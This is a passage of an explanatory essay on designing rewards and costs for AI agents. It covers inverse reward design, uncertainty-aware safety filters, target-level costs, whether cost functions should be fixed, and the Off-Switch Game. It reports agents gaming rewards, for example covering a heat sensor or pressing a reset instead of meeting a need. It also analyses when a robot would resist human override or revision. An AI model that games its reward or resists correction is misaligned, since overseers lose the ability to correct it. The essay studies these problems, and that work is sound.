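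Her test maps had no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same on them whatever value she had given it. Her silence about lava is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless. The robot works out how probable each possible set of true weights w is, given the weights w̃ that Alice wrote:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before the robot sees her reward. The list φ̃ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows her reward on the test maps, and β is how good she is assumed to be at writing rewards. Z(w) stops a set of weights from seeming likely just because it gives everything a high reward. The entry for lava in φ̃ is zero, so the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

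Suppose the target has a reward of 20 and each square of dirt has a reward of -1. The direct route crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, and the detour crosses eight squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible reward values for lava.

| True value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −2 | 12 |
| 0, as written | 18 | 12 |
| +10 | 38 | 12 |

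A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava, and so does one that averages over the three possibilities, because the direct route's average is also 18. Uncertainty changes the choice only if the robot is risk-averse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot rate each route by its worst case, which here favours the detour. In their simulations, this worked better when the robot took the worst case separately at each step.

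Another test used a cue that could appear without the target. During design, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain, but on the new map one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

In a harder version, each square was a list of 50 numbers, with no feature for lava. The robot still avoided lava more often than a literal robot did, but it did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. A frozen detector in LeCun's intrinsic cost could hide unfamiliar states in the same way.

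Because the robot is cautious about anything unfamiliar, it would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that agents would need to ask the designer follow-up questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up. Their method also assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features. If a robot has learned from ordinary smiles that smiles are good, it will count a smile twice as strong as twice as good, so the method offers little protection against exaggerated cues. The robot would also have no reason for doubt if a familiar terrain became dangerous but looked the same.

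### Filters for unfamiliar states

A safety filter checks each action that a planner proposes and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) set out to improve a filter that uses a world model to predict the next state. A trained function then estimates how close the robot would come to a failure from that state, even if it took the best actions to avoid one. If the margin is too small, a backup policy takes over.

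The function learns from futures that the world model predicts, so it also learns the model's errors. In one simulation, the training data never showed a car entering a certain danger zone, and the world model predicted that a car driving in would jump to a safe spot outside.

Seo and colleagues added a small group of networks that each predict the next state. The networks tend to agree where they have had plenty of data and to disagree where they have not. The margin in a state becomes

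margin = min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)},

where ℓ is the output of a trained failure detector, u is the disagreement, ε is the most disagreement allowed and κ sets the scale. A margin below zero counts as a failure. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two values, a reassuring ℓ cannot make up for high uncertainty, as it could in a weighted sum.

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The simulation ran from 1,000 starting positions.

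| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and all uncertainty, including chance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The new filter halved the failure rate to one attempt in five. Also treating randomness as a danger reduced failures slightly further but left many attempts unfinished. The filter conflicts with curiosity, since Plan2Explore rewards an agent for seeking out the same kind of disagreement that the filter avoids.

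Networks trained on the same data can also agree and be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a slippery patch in the path of a simulated car, which made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. But in a more complicated task with a robot arm, the same filter classified so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled.

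Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes. When recent errors are larger, it evaluates each action against a wider range of possible next states and uses the worst result. They tested it on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded movements that had missed. When they gave the world model outdated camera images, their filter made twice as many throws succeed as the best older filter did. But the filter adjusts only after a prediction error, so it can't prevent an accident that is itself the first error.

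Chance events can also be dangerous in familiar surroundings. The same movement of a spatula may slide a fried egg onto a plate or flip it over, depending on how much oil is underneath. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe a filter that makes a robot plan for the worst physically plausible outcome. In tests on a real robot arm, it reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

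A filter has to refuse more safe actions when its encoder gives safe and dangerous states nearly the same description, because blocking one then tends to block the other. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this by sorting recorded actions into groups with similar descriptions. Suppose one group has 60 safe actions and no dangerous ones, another has 30 safe and 1 dangerous, and a third has 10 safe and 9 dangerous. A filter that makes one decision per group and lets nothing dangerous through must refuse the second and third groups, which contain 40 of the 100 safe actions. Of the three designs they compared on a navigation task, the filter with its own encoder, trained only to tell safe from unsafe, refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. LeCun's guardrails might likewise do better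 with their own encoder than with one trained for prediction.

Mootz and colleagues can also cap the probability that a filter accepts a dangerous action, no matter how poor the filter is. The cap holds only if new dangers come from the same distribution as the dangers used to set it, and an engineer cannot assume this in an unforeseen situation.

A filter for unfamiliar inputs should help against exaggerated cues. For a robot that makes people smile, it would probably flag a grotesque animated face. A hall full of people on a hot day is harder to catch. If its even infrared reading looks just like that of an empty warm hall from the training data, the filter won't flag it.

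### Costs with a target level

Engineers can also write a cost that is lowest at a certain level, so that more is not always better. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö built simulated tests for this in 2024, including some in which an agent loses points for eating too much as well as too little. A common formula, which *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) applies to internal states such as stress, is

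cost = ½(s − s\*)²,

where s is the current level and s\* the target.

Suppose a smile detector scores an ordinary happy face at 6 and a grotesque animated one at 12. An agent that maximises the score will choose the animation. If the agent is instead penalised for missing a target of 6, the animation gets a penalty of 18 and the ordinary face gets none, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate. But an animation toned down to score 6 also gets no penalty and may be easier to produce than a happy person, so the target doesn't stop the agent from producing smiles without happiness.

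Squaring also helps an agent balance several needs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that machine learning systems balance objectives badly because designers usually add them together with fixed weights. In a plain sum of shortfalls, one need 4 below its target counts the same as two needs each 2 below. With the squared formula, the single large shortfall adds a penalty of 8 and the two smaller ones add a total of 4, so the agent has more reason to attend to its most neglected need.

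Giving a drive a target level can prevent harm from excess, such as eating sugar when one already has enough energy. This does not help if the target becomes wrong, as when a robot that keeps its battery at 100 per cent gets a new battery that lasts longer if kept at 80 per cent. An agent may also put a great deal of effort into making sure it has hit its target. For example, a machine that has to make exactly 100 paper clips could keep building better instruments to count them.

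An agent can also still relieve a drive directly, without meeting the need behind it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) sets out the standard reward for agents of this kind. It has the same form as Metoyer's, and the agent receives it for any move of its internal state towards the target. A robot therefore gets as much reward for covering its heat sensor as for walking away from the fire. Metoyer's agents failed once they could reset their needs with a press, until he penalised each press heavily enough.

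### Fixed or revisable costs

If people can rewrite an agent's cost function after deployment, they can correct any misfire they notice, but LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable.

There are good reasons for his rule besides the drift he wants to prevent. Anyone able to change the cost could make a safe robot dangerous, and an owner annoyed by a guardrail might weaken it. After each revision, earlier safety tests also no longer apply.

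But the first version of the cost will almost certainly have mistakes, as most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested did. LeCun's own comparison with aviation also counts against fixing the cost permanently, since engineers changed aircraft designs after crashes. A fixed cost also can't adapt to an encoder that keeps learning.

The two positions are partly compatible, because collapse and drift are mainly dangers of letting the agent alter its own cost function. Engineers could prevent the agent from doing that and still keep a secure way to install a new cost function themselves. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a limited form of this for safety filters. The filter trains with many different images as examples of what to avoid, so people can later change the constraint by supplying another image. However, they can only add dangers that the world model can represent.

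An agent that plans far ahead might still resist a revision. *The Off-Switch Game*, also published in 2017 by Hadfield-Menell and others, examines when a robot has a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the robot lets her decide, and she allows the plan only when it is good, the average is 6. Letting her decide is still better as long as she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time.

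A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting for a person's approval, and expects to do worse if that person might make a mistake. An agent that takes a fixed objective literally is in the same position. An agent that treats its objective as evidence of what people want, as in inverse reward design, can treat a revision as better evidence. Engineers would then need to permanently fix the rule for learning from people, and they could get that wrong too.

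### A field of reward design

Researchers have mostly developed these remedies separately. Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's design, calls for systematic study of the problem in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He expects AI research to return to reinforcement learning agents, which language models have overshadowed in the 2020s, and names LeCun among the few who agree.

In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says he wants the field of reward function design to work out which rewards, if any, would produce agents that do not ruthlessly seek power. As in his criticism of LeCun, he points to human social instincts, and he wants researchers to find out how they work. In the discussion of *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a reader asked how this related to existing work, such as inferring rewards from people's behaviour. Byrnes replied that the field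 should have room for that and for many other ideas, including curiosity.

Human instincts are encouraging but weak evidence, because people can also be cruel, especially to strangers. The practical case for such a field is stronger, since researchers evidently published the flawed driving rewards without applying even simple checks. A shared set of tests would also let engineers compare remedies directly. Nobody has yet tried the remedies above on the same agent with all four kinds of misfire, so the table below is based mainly on how each remedy works.

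| Remedy | Exaggerated cue | Empty cue | Changed payoff | Direct relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection, as in egg rejection | Slowly | Slowly, and mimics may keep up | Slowly | Slowly, if it lowers fitness |
| Inverse reward design | Little help if reward is a weighted sum | Helps if another sensor disagrees | No | Helps if another sensor disagrees |
| Filter for unfamiliar states | Helps | Helps only if the scene looks unfamiliar | No | Helps only if the action is unfamiliar |
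| Target-level cost | Helps | No | Helps only against excess | No |
| Revision by people | Helps once they notice | Helps once they notice | Helps once they notice | Helps, but normal readings make it hard to notice |
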